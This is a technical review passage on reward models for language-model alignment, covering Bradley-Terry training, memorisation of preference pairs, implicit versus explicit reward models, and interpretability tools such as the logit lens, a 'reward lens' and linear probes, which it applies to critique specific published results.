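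Xie and colleagues acknowledge this risk and recommend care with noisy data, but they hardly test it in their experiments. They removed pairs with identical ratings from Unified-Feedback, and most of the Skywork pairs consist of the best and worst of five responses, which are unlikely to be near-duplicates. RewardBench's coding pairs are also unusually favourable to NormBT, because a program with a bug is wrong however similar it looks to the correct one, whereas a small update may be right for two summaries that differ by an adjective.

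Giving distant pairs less weight also has a drawback when the distance reflects what matters, as it may between a refusal and harmful instructions. With Llama-3.2-3B and the Skywork data, NormBT lowered accuracy by 1.1 points on Safety and 2.2 on Chat. These drops are small enough to be due to chance, but they are in the sections where we would expect losses from the gradient analysis.

### Which pairs reward models memorise

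A reward model can fit a training pair by learning something general or by memorising that pair. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, separated the two by training the same model many times on different parts of a dataset. They define the memorisation of a pair as

$$\text{average } \sigma(m) \text{ when trained on the pair} \; - \; \text{average } \sigma(m) \text{ when not} .$$

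If a model assigns 0.95 to the labeller's choice after training on the pair and 0.60 without it, the pair's memorisation is 0.35.

The experiments used two datasets in which people rated responses to their own prompts. PRISM has about 58,000 pairs, with responses from 21 chat models. Community Alignment has about 137,000 pairs in the English subset used here, with every response from one Llama model. For each dataset, 25 reward models were trained from Llama-3.2-1B. Each user's pairs were in the training data for 20 of these models and absent for the other five. Training ran for three passes to provoke memorisation, although performance on held-out data peaked after one.

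Verhoeven and colleagues then trained a small network to predict each pair's results from 84 features of the responses, such as length, politeness and refusal, and from the datasets' own records. One of the strongest predictors was the gap between the user's ratings of the two responses. Reward models fitted training pairs with a wide rating gap especially well, but on held-out pairs a wider gap hardly helped, except at the extremes. They conclude that reward models memorise easy pairs, when they should learn a general rule for those and memorise the difficult ones.

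The training loss for PRISM included the rating gap, so some of this pattern may follow directly from the loss. Community Alignment has no such ratings, so the researchers estimated the gap from different users' judgements of the same response, and the model never received it. The same pattern still appeared, so the loss is unlikely to explain all of it.

The Bradley-Terry error term doesn't explain the pattern either. Once a pair has a margin of 2.5, its error is only 0.08, so it should have little further influence. Its gradient could stay large if responses with very different ratings also tend to have representations that are far apart, but neither study measured this. Label noise is another possible cause. When ratings are close, similar pairs may have opposite labels, and their updates would cancel. In that case, it is less clear that a model should memorise difficult pairs, since the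 choice between responses rated 61 and 60 is close to random.

The models also memorised exceptions to shortcuts. On held-out pairs, they tended to favour responses that were longer or complied with the request. They correctly ranked pairs in which the user preferred a short answer or a refusal mainly when they had trained on those pairs. In PRISM, the strongest predictor of memorisation was which chat models had written the two responses. The reward models had learned to recognise the style of popular chat models and had to memorise the cases in which a user preferred a response from a less popular model. Fein and colleagues address length and style cues after training.

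The features explained only 39% of the variation in memorisation for PRISM and 33% for Community Alignment. Some of the unexplained variation is noise, because each held-out estimate used only five models. Verhoeven and colleagues also note that these associations don't establish what the networks compute. In a smaller rerun on PRISM with a 3-billion-parameter model, the groups of features ranked almost identically. All the models were trained with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights (2% of the total here) and usually leads to less memorisation than training every weight.

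### Scores read from token probabilities

A reward model doesn't need a reward head. Any language model can serve as an implicit reward model if its score for a response is

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} ,$$

where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model assigns to the response, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability before training, and $\beta$ is a constant. The score is high if training has made the response more likely. Developers can train both types from the same network with the same pairs and the same Bradley-Terry loss, yet implicit models often rank new responses less accurately.

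Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trace the gap to what each type of score depends on. With fixed hidden states, a training step on one pair changes an explicit model's score for any other response, with hidden state $\bar{h}$, by

$$\Delta r = \eta\, e\, \bar{h}^\top d .$$

The effect of the head update above on a new response's score depends on the response's words only through its hidden state, so a paraphrase with a similar hidden state gets a similar change in score. The formula for an implicit reward model has a term for every pair of token positions across the two responses, and the sign of each term depends on whether the tokens match. Probabilities at each position must sum to 1, so making "agree" more likely can make "concur" less likely, even though they mean the same thing.

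The theorem covers a much simplified case in which the hidden states are fixed, every response is a single token, the learning rate is small enough, and both types of model can fit the training pairs perfectly. The test responses are tokens that never occur in training. Under these conditions, an implicit model's accuracy on the test responses stays at 50% however long it trains. An ordinary language model has one row of output weights for each token, and a training pair changes only the rows of its own two tokens. The rows of two unseen tokens never change, so their scores stay equal.

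An explicit model scores every token with the same $w_r$, so what it learns can carry over to new pairs. With enough training, its reward direction approaches the direction of the shortest vector $u$ that satisfies $u^\top d \ge 1$ for every training pair. The model then correctly ranks every test pair that $u$ ranks correctly. The number of these pairs depends on the hidden states, so the theorem guarantees good generalisation only if the base model already represents the relevant difference consistently.

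The theorem also implies that, with fixed hidden states and unlimited training, a large distance between the chosen and rejected representations would not by itself give a pair lasting influence on the reward direction $u$. Only the pairs for which $u^\top d$ is exactly 1 determine $u$, and these are the hardest to separate along that direction. Real reward models train for only one or two passes over the data, and their hidden states change during training, so the size of early updates still matters.

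Razin and colleagues tested the idea by training all the weights of explicit and implicit reward models on prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. They wrote four responses that agreed, which were always the chosen ones, and four that disagreed. Both types of model reached 100% accuracy on these responses. On paraphrases, explicit models stayed at 100%, but implicit models fell to about 2%. That is far below chance, so training had pushed the implicit models' scores for the paraphrases in the wrong direction.

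Larger experiments used six base models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and two training sets, UltraFeedback (general chat) and RewardMATH. The change of wording was a paraphrase or translation of the responses for the chat models, and a different set of problems for the maths models.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit accuracy | Implicit accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Same kind | 75.2 | 64.6 |
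| UltraFeedback | Changed wording | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| UltraFeedback | Maths and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| RewardMATH | Same kind | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| RewardMATH | Changed wording | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

Explicit models, which have a reward head, handle new wording better, but the implicit models trained on chat did 10 points better on maths and code. The theorem doesn't apply to that result because it concerns unseen tokens rather than unseen subjects. Explicit models also had larger average absolute margins in every row, measured in standard deviations of each model's scores. In the first row, the averages were 1.01 for explicit models and 0.81 for implicit models.

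Razin and colleagues ruled out another explanation, that implicit models do worse because they must learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. They trained both types of model to recognise routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit models judged 99.3% of new cases correctly, slightly more than the explicit models, even though they could not produce a single correct route.

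### Controlling the hidden states and the margins

If good generalisation depends on the base model's hidden states, training may damage what makes a reward head work. The random starting direction of the head adds to the risk, because the first updates push the hidden states along a direction that has no meaning yet. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, addressed this by keeping the original word-prediction output next to the reward head and training both on the same hidden states. The combined loss is

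$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} ,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. In the most reliable version, the text loss rewards the model for assigning high probability to the chosen response, so the hidden states have to remain usable for writing text.

The table shows accuracy after training gemma-2b-it on 40,000 Unified-Feedback pairs. HHH-Alignment and MT-Bench contain different kinds of prompts and responses from those training pairs. The last row comes from a later method in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026), and the gains reported there imply the same baseline figures as the table.

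| Method | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen network, new nonlinear head | 63.9 | 68.6 | 68.2 |
| Plain Bradley-Terry training | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| With text loss | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |
| Bayesian non-negative model | 74.2 | 83.6 | 75.2 |

The frozen network did worst, so the hidden states need to change for the model to learn these preferences. But the text loss improved accuracy most on HHH-Alignment, which suggests that plain training changes them in ways that lower accuracy on unfamiliar data. With 400,000 training pairs, the text loss still added 6.4 points on HHH-Alignment but only 1.1 on Unified-Feedback.

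Another approach limits the scores. Hong and colleagues (2025) linked growth in score size to growth in representation distance, and added a penalty that keeps the scores in each batch centred on zero. When Xie and colleagues tried the penalty on gemma-2b-it, average accuracy on RewardBench stayed at 72.2% and Reasoning accuracy fell by a point. The penalty limits all the scores together, so it doesn't change how much each pair contributes.

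A developer can also tell the reward model how wide each margin should be. Feng, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *LEGEND*, did this for safety, using hidden states from a separate language model with no safety training. They had it answer about 500 harmful questions and paired each harmful answer with a stock refusal. The average difference in hidden state, refusal minus harmful answer, gave them a safety direction $v$ of length 1. For each pair in a preference dataset, they then measured the difference vector along this direction, $v^\top d$, and sorted the results into ten equal groups with target values $t$ from 0.1 to 1. The reward model trains on

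$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(m - t) .$$

Setting a target margin of 1 raises the error for a pair with a margin of 1 from 0.27 to 0.5, so training widens that margin for longer.

Across four reward models, this raised accuracy by an average of 2.1 points on one safety dataset and 2.3 on another, with individual gains ranging from 0.2 to 5.4 points. Estimating the targets with three extra reward models worked about as well but took 3 to 12 times as long. When Feng and colleagues used the whole representation distance instead of the distance along the safety direction $v$, accuracy fell in most cases, by up to 4 points.

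Since every harmless example was a stock refusal, the direction may represent refusing more than being safe. This explanation fits one of the failures, in which the reward model sometimes picked harmless answers unrelated to the question during best-of-N sampling with 32 or 64 responses. The choice of the separate model also matters. When it had 13 billion parameters instead of 7 billion, the two smallest reward models did worse than with no targets.

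Targets don't reliably help outside safety. Xie and colleagues tested the same loss on Unified-Feedback, using rating differences as targets. Average accuracy on RewardBench fell by about a point for both base models. The largest losses on gemma-2b-it were in Chat Hard and Reasoning, where a small difference between two responses can decide which is better.

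## Reading the margin at every layer

Training acts on the margin after the last layer, but the network builds that margin over 32 layers. The residual stream at the last token has the same 4,096 coordinates after every layer, so anyone with the weights can project it onto the reward direction after each layer and track how the margin grows. The technique comes from research on models that predict text.

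### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The logit lens, which dates from 2020, takes the residual stream $h^{(\ell)}$ after an intermediate layer $\ell$ and applies the final normalisation and the output matrix $W_U$, the one that a reward model replaces with its reward head:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h^{(\ell)}) = W_U \, \text{Norm}(h^{(\ell)}) .$$

This is the prediction the model would make if every later sublayer added nothing. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, these predictions move fairly steadily towards the final one.

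*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) showed that the logit lens works less well on some other models. In BLOOM and a small OPT model, the top guess at more than half of the layers was often just the input token. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens systematically favoured some words over others. Averaged over many texts, its predictions at most layers differed from the final output by 4 to 5 bits, measured as a distance between probability distributions. By comparison, the final outputs of a small and a large Pythia model differed by only 0.007 bits.

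Belrose and colleagues identify two causes. The outputs of later sublayers don't average to zero, so leaving them out shifts the prediction. The network may also represent the same feature in different directions at different layers, which they call representational drift. Their tuned lens corrects for both by multiplying the residual stream by a matrix $A_\ell$ and adding a vector $b_\ell$ before the usual normalisation and output matrix. Each layer has its own $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$, trained to make the layer's predictions match the model's final output as closely as possible.

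*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, warns that this training goal can lead a tuned lens to produce something like the final output at a layer where the network is still computing an intermediate step.

### The reward lens

Nadaf's reward lens is a logit lens with $w_r$ in place of the output matrix. For one preference pair, it works as follows:

1. Run the prompt through the network with the chosen response, and save the last token's residual stream after the embedding and after each layer. Do the same with the rejected response.
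2. Project every saved vector onto $w_r$, which gives one number per layer for each response.
3. At each layer, subtract the rejected response's number from the chosen response's number.
4. Find the first layer at which this difference has the same sign as the final margin and at least half its size.

The difference after layer $\ell$ is

$$m^{(\ell)} = w_r^\top \big(h_c^{(\ell)} - h_r^{(\ell)}\big) .$$

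The crystallisation depth is the position of the layer found in step 4, as a fraction of the network's depth. If the final margin is close to zero, the library leaves the crystallisation depth undefined.

The subtraction in step 3 removes one weakness of the logit lens, because anything the later sublayers add equally to every response cancels, as the constant $b_r$ does. Representational drift remains a problem. If the responses differ at layer 15 in a direction other than the reward head's, that difference doesn't appear in $m^{(15)}$, even if later layers turn it into a large margin.

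The curve also normally starts at zero. In a chat format, both texts end with the same marker that closes the assistant's turn, so the last token's embedding is identical. Any difference at that position must come through attention to the words of the response.

### Results for Skywork-Reward and ArmoRM

Nadaf ran the lens on about 695 RewardBench pairs per model: 200 each for helpfulness, safety and correctness, and 95 for verbosity. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the depth across pairs, and the mean absolute final margin.

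| Category | Skywork depth | Skywork final margin | ArmoRM depth | ArmoRM final margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.90 ± 0.13 | 6.4 | 0.73 ± 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Safety | 0.90 ± 0.11 | 9.4 | 0.78 ± 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Correctness | 0.91 ± 0.11 | 4.5 | 0.64 ± 0.34 | 0.02 |
| Verbosity | 0.93 ± 0.06 | 5.2 | 0.68 ± 0.24 | 0.05 |

In a 32-layer network, a depth of 0.90 is around layer 29, so on a typical pair, more than half of Skywork-Reward's margin along $w_r$ appears in roughly the last four layers. Nadaf considers this consistent with a single preference mechanism near the output, and interprets ArmoRM's earlier and more varied depths as a sign of its multi-objective design.

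The models' averages differ by far more than the sampling error from the choice of pairs, which is about 0.01 for Skywork-Reward and 0.02 for ArmoRM. But the average is a poor summary of ArmoRM's correctness pairs. Their depths have a standard deviation of 0.34, compared with 0.29 for depths drawn evenly at random between 0 and 1. A spread that wide means that many pairs cross the halfway mark very early and many others near the end, so few may be close to the average of 0.64.

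Nadaf recommends using the lens only for exploration and checking any important causal claim with activation patching. Even as descriptions, the depths depend on several measurement choices.

### Growth of the residual stream

The logit lens normalises the residual stream at every layer, but the reward lens does not do so at intermediate layers. This matters because the norm of the residual stream usually grows with depth. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, observed rapid growth in Llama 3.1 models, including the 8-billion-parameter size on which Skywork-Reward is built. *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass* reports growth of about 4.5% per layer in GPT2-XL, or roughly eightfold over 48 layers. *LayerRoPE* (2026) reports that the norm commonly grows by several orders of magnitude between the embedding and the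 final layers.

Consider an invented network with six layers, in which the residual streams of both responses always have the same size:

| After layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw margin | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Size of residual stream (last layer = 1) | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Margin divided by size | 2.0 | 3.3 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.7 | 8.0 |

The final margin is 8, and the raw margin reaches half of that, 4, at layer 5, a depth of 0.83. Dividing the margin by the size of the stream moves the halfway point to layer 3, a depth of 0.50.

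The raw curve shows how much of the final margin the network has written so far, because the amounts that sublayers write along $w_r$ stay in the residual stream and the final normalisation divides them all by the same final size. The divided curve shows the margin that would result if the network stopped at a given layer. After layer 3, the network has written an eighth of the final margin, but stopping there would already give a margin of 5 out of 8.

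The divided curve is also closer to what the next sublayer works with, because each sublayer receives a normalised copy of the stream. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) notes that in such networks the next layer's computation depends far more on the stream's direction than on its size. Nadaf uses the crystallisation depth to say when a preference forms, and the divided curve suits that purpose better.

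If the stream never shrinks from one layer to the next, dividing by its size can only enlarge the early margins relative to the last one, so the crossing moves earlier or stays where it was. In that case, if Nadaf's method reads all layers on the same scale, Skywork-Reward's divided depth is at most its raw depth of about 0.90.

How much lower the divided depth could be depends on how the stream grows near the end. Suppose the divided margin reached its final value at layer 10 and then stayed constant. The raw margin would keep growing in proportion to the stream, and would cross the halfway mark where the stream reached half its final size. The stream would only have to double over the last three layers to put that crossing at a depth of 0.90. In the Llama models that Csordás and colleagues examined, layers after the middle of the network change the stream much less relative to its size,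 but the last few layers change it more again. A late jump in size is therefore plausible, and it would produce a late crystallisation depth for almost any preference.

Nadaf reports that leaving out the normalisation makes little difference to the depths, but gives no figures to support this. Nadaf also argues that the missing step affects only absolute magnitudes, which the analysis never compares across layers. But the crystallisation depth does compare them, since it sets each layer's margin against half the final layer's margin.

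Nadaf also says that the intermediate projections are on a slightly different scale from the final layer, which suggests that only the last value includes the normalisation. If so, the halfway mark and the curve are in different units. In the six-layer example, if the final normalisation divided the raw margin by 2, the final margin would be 4 and the raw curve would cross half of that at layer 4. Dividing by 0.5 instead would make the final margin 16 and move the crossing to layer 6.

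Nadaf's lens also omits the gain $g_i$, because it takes $w_r$ directly from the head. If the gain varies a lot between coordinates, the lens measures the margin along a slightly wrong direction.

A rerun could settle all of this by applying the full normalisation, including the gain, at every layer and to each response separately, then reporting the new depths next to the old ones. It should also report the depth at which the residual stream reaches half its final size, because a crystallisation depth close to that figure may reflect growth in the stream rather than anything about preferences. The reward lens takes about 5 seconds per pair on one A100 graphics processor, so rerunning both models would take about two hours.

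### Small final margins

In ArmoRM, categories with larger final margins have later depths. Safety has the largest margin (0.10) and the latest depth (0.78), followed by helpfulness (0.08 and 0.73), verbosity (0.05 and 0.68) and correctness (0.02 and 0.64). Four categories would fall into this order by chance one time in 24, so the pattern is only suggestive, but the rule for finding the depth could easily produce it.

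The rule uses the first layer at which the margin crosses half its final value. If the reward-lens margin fluctuates by up to 0.015 in the early layers for reasons unrelated to the final score, the fluctuations can't reach the halfway mark of 0.05 for a final margin of 0.10, but they can reach the mark of 0.01 for a final margin of 0.02. In the second case, a large enough fluctuation in the right direction at layer 3 counts as crystallisation even if the margin returns to zero at layer 4. Small final margins would therefore lead to earlier and more scattered depths, as they do for ArmoRM. Skywork-Reward's depths don't follow its margins in this way.

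Rounding may also contribute. Nadaf ran both models in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which neighbouring numbers between 0.5 and 1 are 0.004 apart. That gap is negligible for a margin of 6 but is a fifth of a margin of 0.02.

Plotting each pair's crossing depth against its final margin would show whether the early crossings come mainly from pairs with small margins. Another check is to replace the first crossing with the last, the layer from which the margin stays above half its final value. The two are the same for a steadily rising curve, so a large difference between them would indicate noise. Running ArmoRM in 32-bit arithmetic would show how much of that noise comes from rounding.

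### The direction used for ArmoRM

For ArmoRM, the lens projects onto the average of the 19 objective vectors. This average leaves out the gate and the verbosity correction, and it gives verbosity the same weight as safety. On a prompt that invites a dangerous answer, the gate might put most of its weight on safety, and the average direction could even give a higher score to the response that ArmoRM ranks lower.

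Nadaf says that a gate which depends on the prompt would produce this kind of spread in depth. However, the lens uses the same direction for every prompt, so the intermediate projections don't involve the gate. The multi-objective design is also unlikely to have changed how the layers work, because Wang and colleagues built ArmoRM on a frozen older reward model that gives a single score. The two models therefore have the same hidden states for any given text, and ArmoRM's design could affect its depths only through the direction onto which the lens projects those states.

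The way that direction was fitted could itself make projections at early layers noisy. Wang and colleagues used linear regression to fit the objective vectors to the network's final-layer features, and regression can fit coincidences in the data. If two coordinates are almost equal after the last layer, it may give them weights of 10 and −10, so that their large effects nearly cancel. At an earlier layer, where the same coordinates differ by 0.05, these weights would add 0.5 to a score whose scale runs from 0 to 1. Belrose and colleagues found that correlations between coordinates drift with depth and often change sharply at the last layer, so the effects could realistically fail to cancel at earlier layers, though nobody has checked for this in ArmoRM.

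Using ArmoRM's true direction would not be hard, because it is fixed for each prompt. The exact direction that determines the pair's final margin is the sum of the corrected objective vectors, each multiplied by the gate's weight for that prompt. The lens could then project every layer onto it. Projecting the same saved states onto the older model's reward head would be even more informative. If the depths moved up to about 0.90, the difference between ArmoRM and Skywork-Reward would come from the choice of direction, not from the network's layers.

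### Similar curves in the two models

Nadaf also compared the shapes of the two models' curves after converting layers to fractions of depth. The correlations were 0.846 for helpfulness, 0.807 for safety and 0.844 for correctness. Each comes from a single representative pair, and Nadaf offers them as a reason for a larger study rather than a general result.

Two curves that both rise with depth can easily have a correlation of 0.8, even if the margin forms at very different depths. For example, a straight line and a fifth-power curve have a correlation of about 0.82, but the line reaches half its final value at a depth of 0.50 and the fifth-power curve at 0.87. The growth of the residual stream could also push both raw curves upwards in the same way, whatever the responses contain.

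A better comparison would use the change in margin at each layer, which the library already calculates. Two models that built the margin in the same steps would have large changes at the same relative depths. These changes may still share a general trend, so the analysis needs a baseline from mismatched pairs, such as Skywork-Reward's curve for a safety pair compared with ArmoRM's curve for an unrelated helpfulness pair. Only a higher correlation for matched pairs than for mismatched pairs would show that the models process the same comparison similarly. The study should also include reward models outside the Llama 3 family, since these two are closely related.

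Nadaf proposes to repeat the measurements on Skywork reward models of increasing size built on Google's Gemma 2, and expects larger models to crystallise later. Evidence from text-predicting models gives some reason to expect the relative depth to stay the same. Csordás and colleagues fitted linear maps from every layer of a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters to every layer of one with 14 billion. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, as if the larger model spread the same steps over more layers. The comparison covered only this pair of models, and neither was a reward model.

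### What a late margin leaves open

Even with every correction above, the lens would detect only differences along $w_r$. Skywork-Reward's head started as a random direction and trained only briefly. A text-predicting model's output matrix trains with all the layers from the beginning, so the early layers have more opportunity to use the same directions as the output. A late crossing could therefore mean either that the network compares the responses late, or that it compares them earlier and rotates the result onto $w_r$ late.

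Csordás and colleagues provide indirect evidence for an earlier result. They skipped one layer at a time at some token positions in Llama 3.1 models and found that layers in the second half of the network had little effect on later positions, apart from a few near the top. Most of the movement of information between positions therefore seems to happen in the first half. If this is also true of Skywork-Reward, the last token has received most of the relevant information from the response by about layer 16, long before the raw margin reaches half its final size. But these experiments used models that predict text, and usually only ten maths problems.

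An obvious remedy for drift is a tuned reward lens, but it would be a weaker instrument than the tuned lens for text. Leaving the normalisation aside, its output would be

$$w_r^\top (A_\ell h^{(\ell)} + b_\ell) = v_\ell^\top h^{(\ell)} + c_\ell , \qquad v_\ell = A_\ell^\top w_r , \quad c_\ell = w_r^\top b_\ell .$$

In a reward model, the tuned lens has to match only one number, so its matrix reduces to a single fitted direction $v_\ell$, and the lens becomes an ordinary linear probe trained to predict the model's own score. In a text-predicting model, the matrix has to match values for tens of thousands of tokens at once, which limits how it can fit the data. With 4,096 weights and only 695 pairs, the probe could fit the margins perfectly at almost any layer, so a perfect fit would not be evidence that the layer represents the preference. Belrose and colleagues, by comparison, used about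 65 million tokens to train each layer's matrix.

More data would solve the overfitting but not the problem that *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes. If refusals usually get high scores on safety prompts, a probe could predict those scores from a layer that encodes only whether the response is a refusal.

Borrowing the matrices from a text-predicting model would avoid fitting them to the score. Belrose and colleagues trained a tuned lens on LLaMA and applied it to Vicuna, a chat model built from LLaMA. On a dataset of conversations, the lens performed about as well as one trained on Vicuna itself. A researcher could similarly train a tuned lens on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and use its matrices to translate Skywork-Reward's intermediate states into the coordinates of the last layer. The normalisation and the reward head would then be applied to the translated states. An earlier crossing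 with this lens would suggest that drift delays the crossing in Nadaf's results. A late crossing would be harder to interpret, because the matrices preserve what is useful for predicting the next word and may discard part of what the reward head uses.

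## What the base model already supplies

If the reward-lens margin appears only in late layers, the network may compare the responses there, or it may compare them earlier and rotate the result onto the reward direction $w_r$ late. Researchers test whether a layer already contains information about the preference by fitting a probe, usually a linear classifier or regression, to its hidden states and checking the probe's predictions on new examples. If a probe succeeds at a layer where the margin is still near zero, the network has the information before the reward head can use it. Some of that information may predate reward training, since developers build reward models from chat models that have already learned much about good and bad answers.

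### Information that the head cannot yet read

Suppose that hidden states have two coordinates and that $w_r$ is (1, 0), so the head reads only the first. Two preference pairs might look like this:

| | After layer 15 | After layer 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Pair 1, chosen | (0.4, 1) | (2.4, 1) |
| Pair 1, rejected | (0.4, −1) | (−1.6, −1) |
| Pair 2, chosen | (−0.2, 1) | (1.8, 1) |
| Pair 2, rejected | (−0.2, −1) | (−2.2, −1) |
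| Reward-lens margin, each pair | 0 | 4 |
| Accuracy of a probe on the second coordinate | 100% | 100% |

After layer 15, the second coordinate perfectly separates the chosen responses from the rejected ones, but the reward-lens margin is zero. Between layers 15 and 30, a sublayer adds twice the second coordinate to the first for every response. This step adds no new information about the responses, but it produces the whole margin. The crystallisation depth would therefore be late, even though the network had separated the responses by layer 15.

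A preference that is actually computed in a late layer can also produce the same lens curve. Let the first coordinate at layer 15 be 1 if the prompt asks for a short answer and −1 if it asks for a long one, and let the second be 1 for a short response and −1 for a long one. If people prefer the length they asked for, the difference vector is (0, 2) for the first kind of prompt and (0, −2) for the second. No single direction gives both vectors a positive margin, so with equal numbers of each, a linear probe gets half the pairs right. A later MLP sublayer could multiply the two coordinates and write the product along $w_r$, which would determine which response scores higher.

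A linear probe at layer 15 distinguishes these cases, because its accuracy is 100% in the first and 50% in the second. In the second case, no linear readout can extract the preference from the layer, though the layer may still contain the information.

### Preferences at different depths of a chat model

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) studied a chat model's own choices between tasks rather than scores for responses. They showed Google's Gemma-3-27B, which has 62 layers, two tasks at a time, such as a maths problem and a harmful request, and recorded which one it carried out. From these choices they estimated a utility for each of 6,000 tasks, much as the Bradley-Terry model estimates strengths. Linear probes fitted at 20 depths then predicted the utilities from the residual stream at the token that closes the user's turn.

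At layer 2, the probe's predictions already had a correlation of about 0.6 with actual utilities on held-out tasks. The correlation rose smoothly to about 0.83 around layer 32, then declined slowly. The probe's direction took longer to settle. Probes from about layer 26 onwards pointed in roughly the same direction, but those from layers 2 to 17 were nearly at right angles to them. A probe fitted at a late layer also predicted utilities poorly when applied to early layers.

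The reward lens applies a late direction to early layers. In this model, such a lens would have missed much of the preference information in roughly the first quarter of the network. If Skywork-Reward is similar, its crystallisation depth of about 0.90 partly reflects a change of direction between early and late layers.

After so few layers, however, the correlation at layer 2 may come from the probe picking up a task's topic or wording. A model that usually refuses harmful requests will give them low utilities, so a probe that detects harmful topics can predict those utilities without any representation of what the model prefers. Gilg and colleagues could also predict the utilities, though less accurately, from the output of a separate text-embedding model, which captures what a task is about.

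One experiment separated preference from content by changing the preference and keeping the tasks the same. It compared the probe's scores for harmful and harmless tasks on the same topics. With the chat model in its default role, harmful tasks scored 4.52 lower on average than harmless ones. When the prompt gave it an evil persona, they scored 1.15 higher. With a probe on the text-embedding model, harmful tasks scored lower in both cases, by 3.23 and then by 1.01. The direction at layer 32, where this test was run, therefore tracks more than the content of the task. Topic alone could still explain the result at layer 2.

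Another of their tests shows how easily a probe can score well by using topic cues. They removed the probe's direction from the hidden states at layer 32, fitted a new probe to what remained, and repeated this several times. Accuracy barely fell on held-out tasks from familiar topics, but on topics absent from the probe's training data it collapsed after the first removal. A probe for reward-model preferences would need the same check on whole subjects left out of its training set.

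### Decodable does not mean used

A probe shows that an outside observer can extract information from a layer. Testing whether the network itself uses that information requires an intervention.

Gilg and colleagues added the probe's direction to the hidden states of one task's tokens and subtracted it from the other task's. At layer 23, changing the intervention's strength from its most negative to its most positive setting raised the chance that Gemma chose the first task from about 1% to 99%. The effect appeared only at layers 17 to 26, although the probe was most accurate around layer 32.

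They also replaced the state of the token at the end of the user's turn with its state from a run that listed the same two tasks in the opposite order. Doing this at any single layer from 28 to 34 reversed more than half of the choices. At layer 35 the effect nearly vanished, although probes could still decode preferences there, apparently because later tokens already held the information that determined the choice. This drop wouldn't occur at a reward model's last token, because the reward head reads that token's state directly after the final layer.

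Removing the direction barely changed Gemma's choices, which stayed the same in 98–99% of pairs, compared with 75–96% after removing a random direction. Gilg and colleagues think the most likely reason is that the choice depends on many directions, so the model can do without this one. They also mention that removing one direction out of 5,376 may be too small a change to matter. That explanation fits poorly with the random-direction results, since removing some of those directions changed up to a quarter of the choices.

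The probe was more accurate on Qwen-3.5-122B, a larger chat model, than on Gemma (a correlation of 0.946 compared with 0.874). But pushing along the probe's direction changed the chance of choosing a task by only 0.06 on Qwen, compared with 0.94 on Gemma. The Qwen test used only ten pairs of tasks, and the model sends each token through only some of its parts, which may weaken this kind of intervention.

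### Where tuning changes a policy

Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment Is Localized*, approached the base model's contribution from the other side, by looking for the layers in which tuning makes a difference. The experiment compared two policies, Meta's pretrained Llama-3.2-1B and its Instruct version, on 80 preference pairs from Anthropic. Chaudhury replaced the base model's hidden states at one layer with those of the tuned model and measured the change in

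$$\log p(y_c \mid x) - \log p(y_r \mid x) ,$$

the amount by which the model favours the chosen response. The middle layers had the largest effect.

Chaudhury then tried to predict this effect from the distance between the two models' hidden states at each of the 16 layers, using LASSO regression, which penalises large coefficients and sets most of them to zero. Only layer 8 kept a nonzero coefficient, which Chaudhury takes as confirmation that alignment sits in a narrow part of the network.

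The coefficient is −0.18, so pairs with a larger shift at layer 8 had a smaller gain. We would expect a positive coefficient if the shift at that layer produced the benefit of tuning. LASSO also tends to keep one of several correlated predictors and drop the rest, and distances at neighbouring layers are likely to be strongly correlated. The fact that it kept only one layer is therefore weak evidence that the others don't matter.

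The small effect of the late layers is puzzling too. If the replacement covers the whole residual stream, then replacing it after the last layer leaves only the base model's normalisation and output matrix to apply, so the result should be close to the tuned model's own prediction. A small effect there would mean tuning changed the overall preference for chosen responses very little. The larger effect in the middle could then come from giving the base model's later layers states they don't normally receive. The experiment used one pair of small models and no reward model, so it is at most a hint that the middle layers are worth studying.

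### Predicting whether an answer is correct

A reward model has to tell correct answers from incorrect ones, and ordinary language models may already do part of this. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) trained small neural networks, called probes, to use a model's hidden state before it begins to answer to predict whether the answer will be correct. The probes predicted about as well when they kept less than 1% of the hidden state's coordinates, which Xu and colleagues call value neurons.

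Value neurons appeared as early as layers 2 to 4 of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with reinforcement learning. They also appeared in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the chat model from which Liu and colleagues built Skywork-Reward. Predictions were more accurate at the end of the answer, where a reward model would assign its score. A random correct answer mostly had a better than 80% chance of getting a higher prediction than a random incorrect one.

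"Value" here means the model's chance of success on tasks with checkable answers. It covers only the correctness part of what a reward model scores, not tone, length, safety or anything else that affects people's preferences.

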